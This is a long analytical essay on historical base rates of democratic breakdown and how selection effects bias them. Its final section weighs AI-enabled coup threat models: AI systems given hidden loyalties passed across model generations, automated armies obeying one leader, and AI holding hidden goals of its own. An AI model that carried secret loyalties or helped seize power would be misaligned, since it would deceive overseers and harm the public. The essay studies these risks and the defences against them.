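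Some of that rise may reflect which countries were democracies. Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, attributes recent deterioration to the low incomes and unseasoned institutions of many new democracies. In his earlier draft, a model based on income and state capacity up to 1999 predicted almost exactly the number of later breakdowns in three databases. For V-Dem's data, which Boese and colleagues use, it predicted only 19 breakdowns when there were 40. Adding growth and signs of fragility raised the prediction to 46.

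Of the 59 episodes of democratic decline since 1993, 36 ended in breakdown, 11 ended with democracy intact and 12 were still under way in 2019, including those in Brazil and the United States. Boese and colleagues leave out the unfinished episodes and conclude that only about one in five democracies avoids breakdown once a decline begins. By the same method, the survival rate since 1993 is 11 out of 47, or 23 percent. It would be 39 percent if democracy survived all 12 unfinished episodes and 19 percent if it survived none. The finished episodes are also not a random sample, because a coup ends an episode almost at once while a slow decline can continue for many years.

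Brownlee and Miao reached nearly the opposite conclusion with another measure based on V-Dem data. They identified 30 democracies that had backslid between 2000 and 2019, and 22 of them had not broken down. Unfinished cases explain part of the disagreement, because Brownlee and Miao count a democracy that had not broken down by 2019 as a survivor.

The larger difference is in how each study defines a decline. In Brownlee and Miao's data, 20 of the 28 breakdowns happened without prior backsliding. Boese and colleagues can count the breakdown itself as the decline, since a coup alone can lower the score by more than 0.10. Their sample therefore includes nearly all breakdowns, but only those surviving democracies that were badly damaged. Adding the 20 sudden breakdowns to Brownlee and Miao's backsliders would raise the breakdown rate from 27 to 56 percent.

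Other studies give intermediate or lower figures. Brownlee and Miao cite Kurt Weyland's finding that six of thirty populist leaders in Europe and the Americas destroyed democracy. Kaufman's *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (2025) compares two lists of backsliding democracies, one updated through 2024. Twelve of the 22 countries on both lists became electoral autocracies at some point.

| Cases counted | Number | Ended in breakdown |
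|---|---|---|
| Populist leaders (Weyland) | 30 | 20% |
| Backsliding democracies, 2000–2019 (Brownlee and Miao) | 30 | 27% |
| Backsliding democracies on both lists (Kaufman) | 22 | 55% |
| Finished episodes since 1993 (Boese and colleagues) | 47 | 77% |

The best row to use for a forecast depends on what is known about the country. The last row is too pessimistic for a country that has just elected a populist, because most such leaders never cause a drop of 0.10. It is also unsuitable for a country that has already had such a drop but is still a democracy, because it includes breakdowns that happened all at once. Kaufman's row is probably the closest match for a long decline under an elected leader, though its margin of error is wide because it has only 22 cases.

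### Whether wealth helps once a decline has begun

Boese and colleagues found that richer democracies were less likely to enter a decline, but no more likely to survive one once it had begun. If so, wealth lowers the risk of breakdown only by making declines rarer.

They conclude that development has "zero influence" at the second stage, which is more than their evidence can show. The estimate is not statistically significant and comes from 352 country-years of decline, few of them in rich countries. Their model also controls for whether a coup took place. If wealth helps declining democracies survive by keeping the army out of politics, that control would hide part of the benefit.

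Selection may also hide any protection that wealth gives democracies already in decline. A rich democracy that begins to decline is unusual, and whatever outweighed its wealth, such as a dominant party or deep polarization, may also make it more likely to break down. Boese and colleagues correct for this with a model that jointly estimates whether decline begins and whether it ends in breakdown. The correction depends on their assumption that a country's number of earlier declines affects whether a new one starts but not how it ends. That is doubtful, because countries whose democracies have failed before are more likely to see them fail again.

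Their results for other factors are more consistent. Courts that could restrain the executive and a longer history of democracy were both associated with resilience at both stages. Legislative constraints had no clear association with it at either stage. Democratic neighbors seemed to help only once a decline had begun. These are also correlations. If a leader has already weakened the courts, strong courts will tend to look more protective than they are, although the study reduces this problem by using the courts' strength in the previous year.

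Comparing declines that started from similar positions avoids some of these problems. *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell 2024) pairs five democracies that survived a decline led by their own governments with similar ones that did not. Five pairs are enough to suggest why some democracies recover, but too few to establish how much income matters. Kaufman's list doesn't establish this either. Of its five richest countries, the United States, South Korea and Poland had remained democracies by the end of 2024, while Hungary and Turkey had become electoral autocracies.

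## How low a risk the record can support

The 736 country-years that democracies had survived above the Argentine line by 1990 are enough to rule out a high annual risk of breakdown, but far too few to establish a very low one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple way to estimate the risk of something that has never been observed. If every possible level of risk seems equally likely before looking at the data, then after *k* falls in *n* country-years the estimated annual risk is

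(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

For the rich democracies in Przeworski and Limongi's data, none of which fell, this gives 1/738, or 0.14 percent a year. At that rate, a country would have about a 4 percent chance of breakdown over 30 years. Another common starting assumption, from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in effect counts half a fall instead of one and gives 0.07 percent a year.

An upper bound avoids that choice. If the annual risk is *p*, the chance of no falls in 736 country-years is (1 − *p*)^736. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is 0.41 percent, at which we would expect three falls, and it is smaller for any higher risk. At 0.41 percent a year, a country has an 11.5 percent chance of breakdown over 30 years.

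Lowering this bound to 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 country-years without a fall, or 750 years for a group of forty democracies. Reaching Przeworski's figure of 1 in 1.8 million would take the same group about 135,000 years. Estimates that low must come mainly from a model's assumptions about how risk declines with income or experience.

### Relaxing the assumptions

These calculations assume that every country-year above the line has the same risk and that one country's fall is independent of another's. They also use a line set at the income of the richest democracy to have fallen. If the group instead starts at $6,000, it includes Argentina and has one fall in 740 country-years. Laplace's estimate then doubles to 0.27 percent, and the upper bound rises to 0.64 percent a year, or 17.5 percent over 30 years.

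Risk probably also varies within the group, since incomes ranged from just above $6,055 to $18,095. If risk keeps declining as income rises, the group's average overstates the risk for the United States. But restricting the group to richer countries leaves less evidence. Above $7,000 there were 619 country-years and no falls, which gives an upper bound on the risk of 0.48 percent, higher than the bound for the whole group.

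The record also provides less evidence if each country is permanently either fragile or sturdy, as in Svolik's 2008 model. Another year of survival in a sturdy country then adds no information, so the record is closer to 32 observations, one per country, than to 736. Even if every fragile democracy would certainly have fallen by 1990, a record with no failures is consistent with up to about 9 percent of democracies that reach this income being fragile.

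Some fragile democracies would have survived by luck. The 32 democracies spent an average of 23 years above the line, and a democracy with a 5 percent annual risk of falling has a 31 percent chance of lasting that long. Allowing for this raises the share that could have been fragile to about 13 percent.

Assuming that countries have fixed types does not raise the estimated risk for survivors as a group. If 13 percent of countries were fragile when they crossed the consolidation threshold, only about 4 percent of those that survived the next 23 years would be. A survivor picked at random would have roughly a 3 percent chance of falling over the next 30 years, well below the 11.5 percent bound for equal risks. A fragile survivor, however, would have a 79 percent chance. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether anything about a particular country suggests that it is fragile.

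The assumption of independence is probably the least realistic. *Why Democracies Survive*, by Brownlee and Miao, notes that nearly two-thirds of the world's democracies collapsed in the 1920s and 1930s. If rich democracies fall mainly when a shared danger arises, such as a depression or an aggressive great power, the 1997 data amount to only about forty independent observations, one per year. Forty years without such a danger are still consistent with a 7 percent chance of one each year. A record with no collapses also can't show how many democracies such a danger would bring down.

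Brownlee and Miao estimate that, after accounting for income and other factors, the annual risk of breakdown was two percentage points higher between the wars than in other periods. Adding two points to their estimate of the annual risk for a democracy with an income of $20,000 would cut its chance of lasting twenty years from 97 to 65 percent. This may exaggerate how much another such period would affect rich countries, because their model adds the same two points at every income and hardly any interwar democracy was rich by today's standards.

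### Adding the years since 1990

By 1999 the record had grown to about 1,000 country-years, still without a fall. Brownlee and Miao's data run to 2019 and cover 5,563 country-years in 235 spells of democracy at all income levels. They report two breakdowns above the line, in Turkey and the Maldives, but not the number of country-years above it.

In the 1990s, about 29 democracies were above the line in an average year, and several in central Europe later joined them. An estimate of 35 a year from 2000 to 2019, which is probably too low, adds 700 country-years and brings the total to about 1,700. This total combines data sets with different coding rules, so the following figures are approximate.

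| Falls counted through 2019 | Laplace's estimate, per year | 95% upper bound, per year | Upper bound over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06% | 0.18% | 5% |
| One | 0.12% | 0.28% | 8% |
| Two (Turkey and the Maldives) | 0.18% | 0.37% | 11% |
| Six (all the disputed cases) | 0.41% | 0.70% | 19% |

The almost one thousand country-years added since 1990 cut the estimated risk by more than half if none of the disputed cases counts. But if Turkey and the Maldives count, the estimate is slightly higher than it was in 1990.

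All six disputed falls happened after 1999. If the risk had been constant, the chance that two falls would both happen in the last 700 country-years is about 17 percent, so Turkey and the Maldives alone are weak evidence that rich democracies have become less safe. For six falls, the chance is only about 1 in 200. That would be strong evidence of a rising risk, unless the broader rules needed to count all six would also add falls before 2000 that the older rules missed.

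The United States may be another case. *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt, 2026) argues that it has become a competitive authoritarian regime, although V-Dem still classes it as an electoral democracy. Extending the count through 2025 at the same pace gives about 1,900 country-years. If Turkey, the Maldives and the United States were the only falls, the upper bound would be 0.41 percent, the same as in 1990.

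### Treisman's estimates for the United States

The best argument for a much lower risk is that the United States is better protected than the average rich democracy. Treisman's models, which account for income, growth, democratic experience and other traits, give the following risks for the United States, using the latest data available for each measure of democracy. The last column assumes that the risk stays constant.

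| Measure of democracy | Annual risk | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House "free" status | 0.6% (1 in 170) | 17% |
| V-Dem | 0.07% (1 in 1,400) | 2% |
| Polity | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) | 1% |
| Lexical Index | 0.00002% (1 in 5 million) | 0.0006% |

By the Polity measure, Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to lose its democracy as the United States was in 2018, and Chile in 1972 was 234 times as likely. Greece in 1949 had the lowest estimated risk among democracies that failed, about five times the American risk. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62 percent in a year for the country's risk to match Chile's.

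Treisman also tested his models on breakdowns they had not been fitted to. With data up to 2017, the V-Dem model placed four of the seven electoral democracies that failed in 2019 and 2020 among the twenty at greatest risk. A machine-learning project with about 450 explanatory variables had identified three. In *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* (2024), Treisman suggests that people overestimate the fragility of democracy because a collapse is easy to imagine.

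These tests show that his models rank countries well, but not how large the smallest risks are, since multiplying every country's risk by five would leave the ranking unchanged. His simpler model also accurately forecast the total number of breakdowns from 2000 to 2018 (22 in the Polity data), but that total is little affected by the smallest risks. If forty rich democracies had each faced a risk of 0.4 percent a year instead of 0.04, the expected total would have risen by fewer than three, a difference that chance could easily hide.

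The American estimates also extrapolate well beyond the democracies that fell. By Treisman's figures, the United States had an income of $55,000 in 2018 and, in the Polity data, 218 years of democracy. Leaving out foreign occupations, the richest democracy to have fallen had an income of about $26,000, and the oldest had lasted 52 years. Most breakdowns happened in countries with incomes below $10,000 and less than twenty years of democracy.

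The Lexical Index figure deserves the least confidence. In that model, each doubling of a country's years of democracy divides the risk by more than a billion, before allowing for the model's separate time trend. An effect that large is more likely to come from the statistical method than from how democracies work. Treisman warns against taking any of the exact numbers too seriously and offers them as rough guides.

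Even a small doubt about the model matters when the estimate is this low. Suppose an analyst is 99 percent sure that the American risk is 1 in 5 million a year, but sees a 1 percent chance that it is 0.4 percent a year. The analyst's overall estimate should be about 1 in 25,000 a year, or 200 times the model's figure.

The Polity database stopped classifying the United States as a democracy in 2020, recording the event that Treisman considered so unlikely. Treisman allows that this could be correct, in which case something very rare had happened, but he rejects the change because Polity's explanation did not fit its own criteria or its treatment of other countries. His other three sources still counted the country as a democracy. Rejecting a coding error is legitimate, but a forecaster should be just as willing to question surprising classifications that make democracy look safer.

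### Brownlee and Miao and their critics

Brownlee and Miao also argue that elected leaders find it hard to end democracy. To become a dictator, a leader has to stop elections from removing the government even after many voters have turned against it. Rival parties will resist, and some of the leader's former supporters may too. Brownlee and Miao cite a study by Christopher Carothers of 35 regimes that had once been competitive authoritarian. By 2018 more than half had become electoral democracies, and fewer than a fifth had come under lasting one-party rule headed by a dictator.

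The statistical model is less informative about very rich countries than its 97 percent survival figure for an income of $20,000 suggests. It estimates a democracy's chance of lasting twenty years at 60 percent for an income of $5,000 and 75 percent for $10,000. Together, the three figures imply that the annual risk falls by a little over one percentage point each time income doubles. On that pattern, the risk would reach zero not far above $20,000 and be about −1 percent at $40,000, which is impossible. Models of this type can give useful averages, but they can't measure very small risks.

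In *The Danger Is Real* (2022), one of four replies published with the article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Mounk objected that Brownlee and Miao had prematurely classified Hungary and the United States as democracies that had backslid and survived. He argued that counting unfinished cases as survivals assumes the reassuring conclusion the study is supposed to test. He accepted that affluence was still a powerful predictor of stability. His objection applies more to the claim that backsliding seldom leads to breakdown than to the income finding, because a country that is still a democracy has survived up to that year, whatever happens later.

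Ginsburg (2022), in *The Value of “Tyrannophobia”*, argued that fear of tyranny helps to keep democracies alive. If so, the clean record depends partly on that fear, and citizens who relaxed because of the record could raise the risk. He also thought that Brownlee and Miao had not distinguished clearly enough between breakdown and backsliding. Hyde and Saunders (2022), in *Follow the Leader*, agreed that rich democracies still do not die but warned that they can weaken seriously. The fourth reply, *Questioning Backsliding* (Bermeo 2022), raised questions about the structural arguments behind the optimistic forecasts.

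Brownlee and Miao replied in *A Quiet Consensus* (2022) that their critics broadly agreed with them that wealthy democracies endure. The critics largely did, but only about a narrow outcome. In a 2022 Democracy Paradox interview, *Jason Brownlee Believes We Underestimate Democratic Resilience*, Brownlee reserved the term autocracy for rule by a single faction and said that a regime where the opposition regularly wins more than 30 percent of the vote is not authoritarian. Hungary was still a democracy by that test, and he saw a serious prospect that voters would eventually replace its government. They did in 2026, which counts in favor of his judgment. But the test cannot detect the damage a government does while its opponents still have a chance of winning.

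### What they have said since Trump's return

In December 2024, a month before Donald Trump took office again, Brownlee was still optimistic. He told the Austin Chronicle (*UT Expert Remains “Bullish” on U.S. Democracy*, 2024) that Trump's plans looked to him more like an agenda for plunder than for autocracy. He compared Trump to Rodrigo Duterte, the Philippine president whose government violently repressed its citizens but who left office when his term ended in 2022. If Trump sought a third term, Brownlee said, he would ask whether the election was still competitive.

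Treisman was more cautious in 2026 than in his earlier forecasts. In an interview with Gultasli, *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, he said that Trump would move toward a more authoritarian system if he were free to. He saw significant resistance, though less than he had hoped for, and thought it too early to say whether American democracy faced a severe challenge it would overcome or a long decline. He thought no indicator can reliably distinguish a temporary setback from a lasting change while it is happening. He still separated backsliding from democratic collapse, so he had not abandoned his estimates. But if no indicator can identify a lasting change in time, we can't tell from his models whether the conditions behind their low estimates still hold.

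According to Real Progress' *Democracy Is in Danger, and Not Only in the United States* (2026), Przeworski acknowledged in an August 2026 paper that he had been wrong about the United States, but called it a "black swan" and stressed that democracy was surviving in many other places. By his own definition American democracy had not broken down, so events had not strictly refuted his estimate of 1 in 1.8 million. But the United States was among the safest democracies under his model, so calling it an exception offers little reassurance about other rich democracies.

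Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* reports surveys in which political scientists rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then rose to 60 in July 2026, recovering only half of the loss. The rise is some evidence against a continuous slide, but the ratings do not measure the chance of breakdown.

### Selection inside the models

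These models reduce some of the selection problems in the raw record by including the democracies that fell, counting time in country-years and comparing countries with different incomes and histories. But the number of years that a country has been a democracy is itself a measure of survival, so its estimated effect combines any real benefit of experience with the effect of fragile democracies having fallen earlier.

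If experience makes a democracy more resilient, some of that protection should carry over to a new danger. But if experience shows only that the country withstood earlier dangers, we may learn little from it about how the country would handle a different one.

Treisman's models also leave out polarization, which Przeworski suspects may endanger even rich democracies. Treisman looked for a measure covering enough countries and years but rejected V-Dem's, partly because experts who know that a democracy collapsed are likely to remember it as divided. By V-Dem's measure, the United States in 2020 was more polarized than Rwanda in 1994. Treisman had good reason to leave polarization out, but his low estimate of the risk to the United States does not account for it.

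The finding that wealth and age protect democracy also comes largely from a time when coups were the main threat, as AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* points out. In draft chapters on democratic erosion, Stokes finds that inequality matters more than national wealth or the age of a democracy, and that its effect is stronger in wealthy democracies. This result does not contradict the income finding, because erosion often stops short of breakdown, but it suggests that a forecaster should not assume wealth protects equally against every threat. Kaufman, in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, sees American wealth as a reason for hope but warns that its link to democratic survival may weaken.

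Nobody can say exactly what percentage of the clean record is due to selection. The four explanations overlap, because wealth may have helped determine which democracies survived, and changing the definition of a fall changes the evidence for all four. An exact figure would also require knowing how many democracies that fell while poor would have lasted if they had been rich.

| Explanation | Main evidence | Effect on the estimated risk |
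|---|---|---|
| Definition | Counting two disputed falls instead of none triples Laplace's estimate through 2019, and counting six multiplies it by seven | Raises it if the forecast covers long periods of authoritarian rule that voters later end |
| Chance | A clean record to 1990 is compatible with an annual risk of up to 0.41 percent, and including Argentina allows up to 0.64 percent | Raises it above zero and leaves a wide range |
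| Sorting | Young democracies fall more often, and up to about 9 percent of the countries reaching the Argentine line could be fragile, or more if some were lucky | Lowers it for long-standing survivors as a group, but raises it for new democracies judged by the survivors' record |
| Protection from wealth or experience | Richer and older democracies fall less often, but the evidence from changes within countries is imprecise | Lowers it for the richest and oldest democracies, as long as the protection works against current threats |

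## What the record implies for an AI-enabled seizure of power

Everyone who has overthrown a democracy so far has needed soldiers to obey or at least stay in their barracks, and officials to keep the state running. This help has been very hard to get in rich, long-established democracies, which may be a large part of why they have lasted. The main argument that AI could end their record of survival is that it might replace the help of soldiers and officials.

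### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI companies are the most likely to try. The AI they have in mind would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers. They wrote that such AI was far beyond the systems of the time, but that many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years.

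They see three main dangers:

- AI systems that replace soldiers or officials could be loyal to one leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders. In an international crisis, the army might deploy them before anyone had settled what they should do if an order was illegal.
- AI systems could appear to serve the public while secretly working for someone else. A chief executive whose company had automated its research could order its AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation could pass it on, until it reached the systems that run the army.
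- A few people could have exclusive access to much more capable AI than anyone else, and use it to plan a takeover, break into military systems or build weapons in secret.

Coups have often needed very few soldiers. Forethought's examples include the 60 troops who removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. On AXRP, Davidson explains such cases with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Nobody in an army wants to fight on the losing side, so plotters mainly have to convince the other units that the coup has already succeeded, which is why they seize radio stations. Davidson infers that a plotter could take power with the loyalty of only 10 percent of an automated army's machines if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

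If Singh is right, old democracies are safe because almost every officer expects the others to refuse to join a coup, rather than because plotters can't recruit a few soldiers. An automated army would lack this safeguard unless somebody designed it to refuse illegal orders.

### Davidson's estimates

Davidson has estimated the risk of an AI-enabled coup at least twice. In a 2025 interview for the Future of Life Institute podcast, Gus Docker asked him about the risk over the next 30 years. Davidson guessed "10% or something" for the United States, according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He put the risk from existing political trends, ignoring AI, at around 2 percent. The podcast's list of topics mentions estimates for both 5 and 30 years, but for five years he said only that there was some risk, because AI might soon automate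 AI research and then improve very quickly.

On AXRP he again gave 10 percent for the United States, this time without specifying a time period, and called the number "very made up". He thought some of the conditions for a coup were fairly likely, such as a very small number of companies developing superintelligent AI with few checks on their chief executives. He was less sure that an executive would create a secret loyalty before safeguards were in place, or that the plan would then work. He suggested 40 percent for each of these two steps, or 16 percent for both, so the earlier conditions would together have to be about 60 percent likely to give a total of 10 percent. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a president and a company are separate threats.

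None of this reasoning uses historical rates. Only the 2 percent figure resembles one, and Davidson did not say how he arrived at it. It happens to match the 30-year risk implied by Treisman's model based on V-Dem data.

The historical record does not clearly contradict the 10 percent estimate either. The estimate is within the 30-year upper bound from the record to 1990, even if AI adds no risk. Whether it is within the bound from the record to 2019 depends on how many of the disputed falls count.

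### What definition, chance and sorting leave behind

To the extent that the record is clean by definition, it gives a forecaster no information about AI. An AI-enabled seizure of power also might not count as a breakdown under those definitions. If AI systems secretly loyal to a company ran the ministries and the army, the company could hold the real power while contested elections continued, and under the 1997 rules the country would still count as a democracy. The chance of a seizure could then be higher than the chance of a recorded breakdown, but the argument from the record assumes that every seizure would be recorded as a breakdown.

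Even if consolidated democracies have survived partly by chance, their record still sets an upper bound on the annual risk of a fall, but only under conditions like those in the data. None of the country-years came from a time when AI could replace an army. For such a time, with no country-years and no falls to count, Laplace's formula gives a risk of 50 percent a year, which is just its starting assumption.

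The surviving democracies are probably sturdier than those that fell, but the evidence for this comes from the dangers they have already faced. They may have no resistance to a new danger, such as an AI-enabled seizure of power. Svolik's model has the same limitation, since the democracies it classes as consolidated are those that the dangers of their time were very unlikely to bring down.

How much past survival counts therefore depends on how similar the new danger is to the old ones.

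| Form of AI-enabled seizure | Closest historical cases | Relevance of past survival |
|---|---|---|
| An elected leader uses AI to outmaneuver opponents and replace officials | Takeovers in Venezuela and Turkey | Considerable, while courts, rival parties and officials can still resist |
| A leader orders loyal military robots to carry out a coup | Military coups | Small, if the refusal of soldiers was the main safeguard |
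| A small group hacks into military robots | None | Very small |
| A company creates secret loyalties or builds its own weapons | Foreign companies that backed coups in poor countries | Very small |

Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage a coup, and he gave two reasons. The weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the state, and armies buy from several suppliers, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and suppliers would not have to conspire if one company's AI designed all the weapons.

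### Whether wealth would still protect democracy

If wealth causes democracies to last, it will protect them only as long as the mechanism behind that effect continues to work. In Przeworski and Limongi's account, people in a rich country don't try to overthrow democracy because they would gain fairly little by seizing the whole economy and lose a lot by fighting for it.

AI could increase what a ruler gains by seizing power. Dictators have always had to share their gains with the army, officials and allies. According to Forethought, a ruler with enough AI could replace all of them, including the coup's own supporters. The government might also fund itself from AI companies instead of taxes on ordinary people, which would give it less reason to keep them prosperous. Forethought compares this with the "resource curse" of oil-rich states, whose governments tend to be less accountable. Przeworski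 and Limongi left the most oil-dependent countries out of their data, so their finding may not apply to a country that earned most of its income from AI.

The fight could also do less economic damage. A coup carried out by hacking might destroy very little, and strikes would be less damaging if machines could do the strikers' jobs. Robots might also quickly rebuild whatever was destroyed, which would weaken the 1997 argument that rich economies recover slowly. But an economy that relied on a few large data centers might be easy to cripple.

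In Przeworski's 2004 model, the protection is sensitive to such changes. In the earlier example, a friendly dictatorship would give the rich three times the average income, and a coup has a 70 percent chance of success. The rich then stop backing coups once the country's average income exceeds 1.7 times the lowest possible level.

If the dictatorship would give them four times the average and the coup has an 80 percent chance of success, the threshold rises to 64 times the lowest level. Only a few of the richest countries in the 1997 data were above that. AI could increase what they would receive by reducing what the dictator has to pay the army, and it could also make the coup more likely to succeed.

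AI might also make the whole country much richer, which protects democracy in this model, but only weakly, because income enters as a logarithm. If a coup has a 70 percent chance of success, a tenfold rise in average income would offset only an increase in the coup backers' reward from three times the average to about five times.

A good objection to using the model this way is that it assumes the dictator keeps paying the rich after the coup. A dictator with a loyal AI army would not need the rich, and if they foresaw this, they would have a strong reason to defend democracy whatever the country's income. This would be a safeguard as long as plotters needed wealthy backers, but a president who already commanded the AI army, or a chief executive who had built it, might not need them.

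Experience of elections could also lose some of its protective effect. Przeworski argues that countries with many past changes of government are safe because the losers expect another chance to win. If the winners could use AI to make sure they never lost again, a defeat might be permanent, and parties would have much more reason to resist accepting one.

### Whether rulers would still need people

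Rob Wiblin, interviewing Davidson on 80,000 Hours, cited the cliché that "no person rules alone". Even a dictator cannot personally collect the taxes or carry all the guns. According to Davidson, one military government in Ghana became so unpopular that it returned power to a more democratic one, because the country could not function well without the cooperation of other groups.

Davidson thinks the need for human cooperation will constrain a leader until AI can fully replace people. An officer who uses AI to plan an operation can still refuse to carry it out, but once AI can do the whole job, the leader no longer needs the officer. The American military is a particularly important case because its members are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. He doubts that existing law clearly forbids building robots that simply obey the president, since nobody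 had such robots in mind when writing it.

A forecaster can partly observe how far AI has weakened a democracy's protection against a seizure of power. Davidson suggests watching how much of the government and the army AI has taken over, whether it refuses illegal orders, and how much Congress and the courts know about its use. As long as soldiers and civil servants are still people, a democracy keeps most of the protection it had against earlier plotters, though it would be less well protected against an elected leader. Davidson thought that the AI of 2025 could already make surveillance and censorship easier but could not give one person complete control.

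Some evidence suggests that democratic institutions by themselves have prevented fewer coups than the record of democracies implies. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) fits a model of political upheaval to data with 398 coup attempts, of which 173 succeeded. In its simulation of a more democratic world, attempts fall by about 7 percent and successful coups by about 6 percent. The paper offers its simulations only as illustrations, and the result depends on how much more democratic the simulated world is. But if the effect is this small, most of the difference in coups between democracies and other countries comes from something else about them. A forecaster would then need to know what that is before assuming that it would also stop an AI-enabled coup.

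### Reasons to expect democracies to hold

Correcting the historical record for selection does not make the estimated risk high. Even with all six disputed falls counted, Laplace's estimate is only 0.41 percent a year. Anyone who thinks a rich democracy is likely to fall within a decade or two therefore needs a reason beyond that record, such as AI or recent events in that country.

A plotter would also have to get past the defenders before replacing them. Courts can block an order to automate a ministry. Wealthy people and companies can pay for lawsuits and election campaigns, and opposition parties can win elections, as Hungary's did in 2026 after sixteen years out of power. Davidson himself told Docker that a coup by the government would not be easy. Many officials would have to take part, and the AI companies would notice the strange restrictions on their systems and could go public.

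A coup by a company would face technical obstacles. On AXRP, Davidson pointed out that an automated army would consist of hundreds of different systems, which the conspirators would have to control without the army's reviewers noticing. A new test could also expose a secret loyalty years after the company created it. He was unsure whether such a plan could work.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested another deterrent. A company that can give an AI hidden goals should worry that the AI already has hidden goals of its own, and that a coup would put the AI in power instead of the company. Davidson was mostly unconvinced, because the company might have good private tests for hidden goals. He agreed, though, that a company with this worry would hesitate to push its AI into the army, and that other companies' systems could then control too much of the army for a coup to succeed.

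Defenders can use AI too. Davidson proposes that two companies check each other's systems for secret loyalties, or that one company's AI control a military robot while another's can shut it down. This would make a secret plot much harder, but it would do less to stop a president who openly demanded obedient robots, because the government decides which software the robots run.

If democracies get through the transition, he expects them to be safer than they are now, because AI systems throughout the government could refuse to help anyone seize power. Forethought also believes that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. These are reasons to think the danger can be avoided, but most of the safeguards still depend on decisions by the governments and companies they are meant to restrain.

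### Whether to start from the record at all

A prior is the probability a forecaster starts with before considering the details of a case. The best argument for using the record as a prior is that it already covers much technological change. Since 1950, rich democracies have acquired nuclear weapons, television, computers and the internet, all of which gave governments or companies new powers, and hardly any of these democracies have fallen. Treisman's warning that people overestimate dangers that are easy to imagine also applies to stories about robot armies.

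Other writers think the record depends on conditions that AI could end. In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), Moritz von Knebel argues that unusual circumstances allowed modern democracies to arise and persist, and that these may not last. Davidson suggested to 80,000 Hours that one such circumstance was the benefit industrial economies got from an educated and free population, which a country with advanced AI might not need to stay competitive. He said that the rarity of military coups in democracies "may not continue to apply".

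The political scientist Ian Bremmer has changed his mind in a similar way. His "J-curve", a graph of openness and political stability, rested partly on the claim that mature democracies are stable because they are open. In an Oman Observer commentary, he writes that AI may make closed systems more stable than open ones.

Several papers on AI risk also say that democracies could fall. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated armies could make coups more likely. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that AI could replace the many conspirators a coup has traditionally needed, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligent system. These papers add little independent support, because the first and third cite Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, and the second makes essentially the same argument.

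*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile's 1973 coup as a precedent for a sudden takeover by AI itself. The coup shows that an old democracy can fall in a day, but a case chosen because the democracy fell can't show how often this happens. The coup also depended on the cooperation of human soldiers, which AI might make unnecessary.

Von Knebel's argument is a good reason to trust the historical rate less. But it does not show how much higher the new rate should be, or rule out that AI will make democracies safer.

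Forecasters who start from history must choose which countries to compare. In an online discussion about the chance of an American coup, one participant suggested that "the base rate is like .3%" for long-lived democracies in general, but "more like 3%" for presidential ones. The participant did not give a period, a source or a definition of a coup. If the figures are annual, they imply a 9 percent chance of a coup over 30 years based on the first group, or 60 percent based on the second.

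An annual risk of three percent is close to the coup rate Svolik found in new democracies, and many presidential democracies have been young and fairly poor. A democracy that always faced this risk would have a 0.2 percent chance of lasting 200 years, so the figure is a poor estimate for the United States. The lower figure is more plausible, but it is based largely on parliamentary countries such as Sweden and New Zealand. The same participant noted that the democracies most like the United States had coups long ago, which leaves no close match among the survivors.

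### An illustrative calculation

The following example shows how much the historical rate matters compared with assumptions about AI. It uses two annual risks: 0.07 percent, Treisman's estimate for the United States using V-Dem data, and 0.4 percent, close to the highest risk consistent with the clean record to 1990. It assumes that AI multiplies the risk for 10 of the next 30 years and has no effect in the other 20. The multipliers are invented, and the first represents AI that makes democracy safer.

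| AI multiplies the annual risk for ten years by | 30-year risk, starting from 0.07% a year | 30-year risk, starting from 0.4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.6% | 9% |
| 1 (no effect) | 2.1% | 11% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 18% |
| 10 | 8% | 39% |
| 30 | 20% | 74% |

Choosing the higher historical rate, which is six times the lower one, raises the result by a factor of between four and six. The choice of multiplier matters more, mainly because the largest is ninety times the smallest and nobody has data that would exclude either.

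Davidson's estimates also imply a multiplier. If his 10 percent is the total risk and 2 percent is the risk without AI, AI would have to multiply the annual risk by about 13 for ten years. He expects the danger to appear and be settled within about four years, possibly without an election in between. Over four years, the multiplier would have to be about 30.

Multiplying the historical rate is also the wrong method for some of the dangers. It makes sense when AI helps someone do what people have tried before, such as an elected leader weakening the courts. Where such attempts almost never succeed, even a large multiplier gives a small risk. At Treisman's lowest estimate for the United States, 1 in 5 million a year, the risk over 30 years would be about 1 in 16,000 if the rate were 30 times normal for ten of those years.

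A company that secretly builds its own army would be a new danger, so its risk has to be added to the historical risk. If the chance of this were 5 percent over 30 years, the total would be about 5 percent using Treisman's lowest estimate of the historical risk and about 7 percent using his V-Dem estimate. The forecast would then depend almost entirely on whether such a plan could work and whether anyone would stop it.
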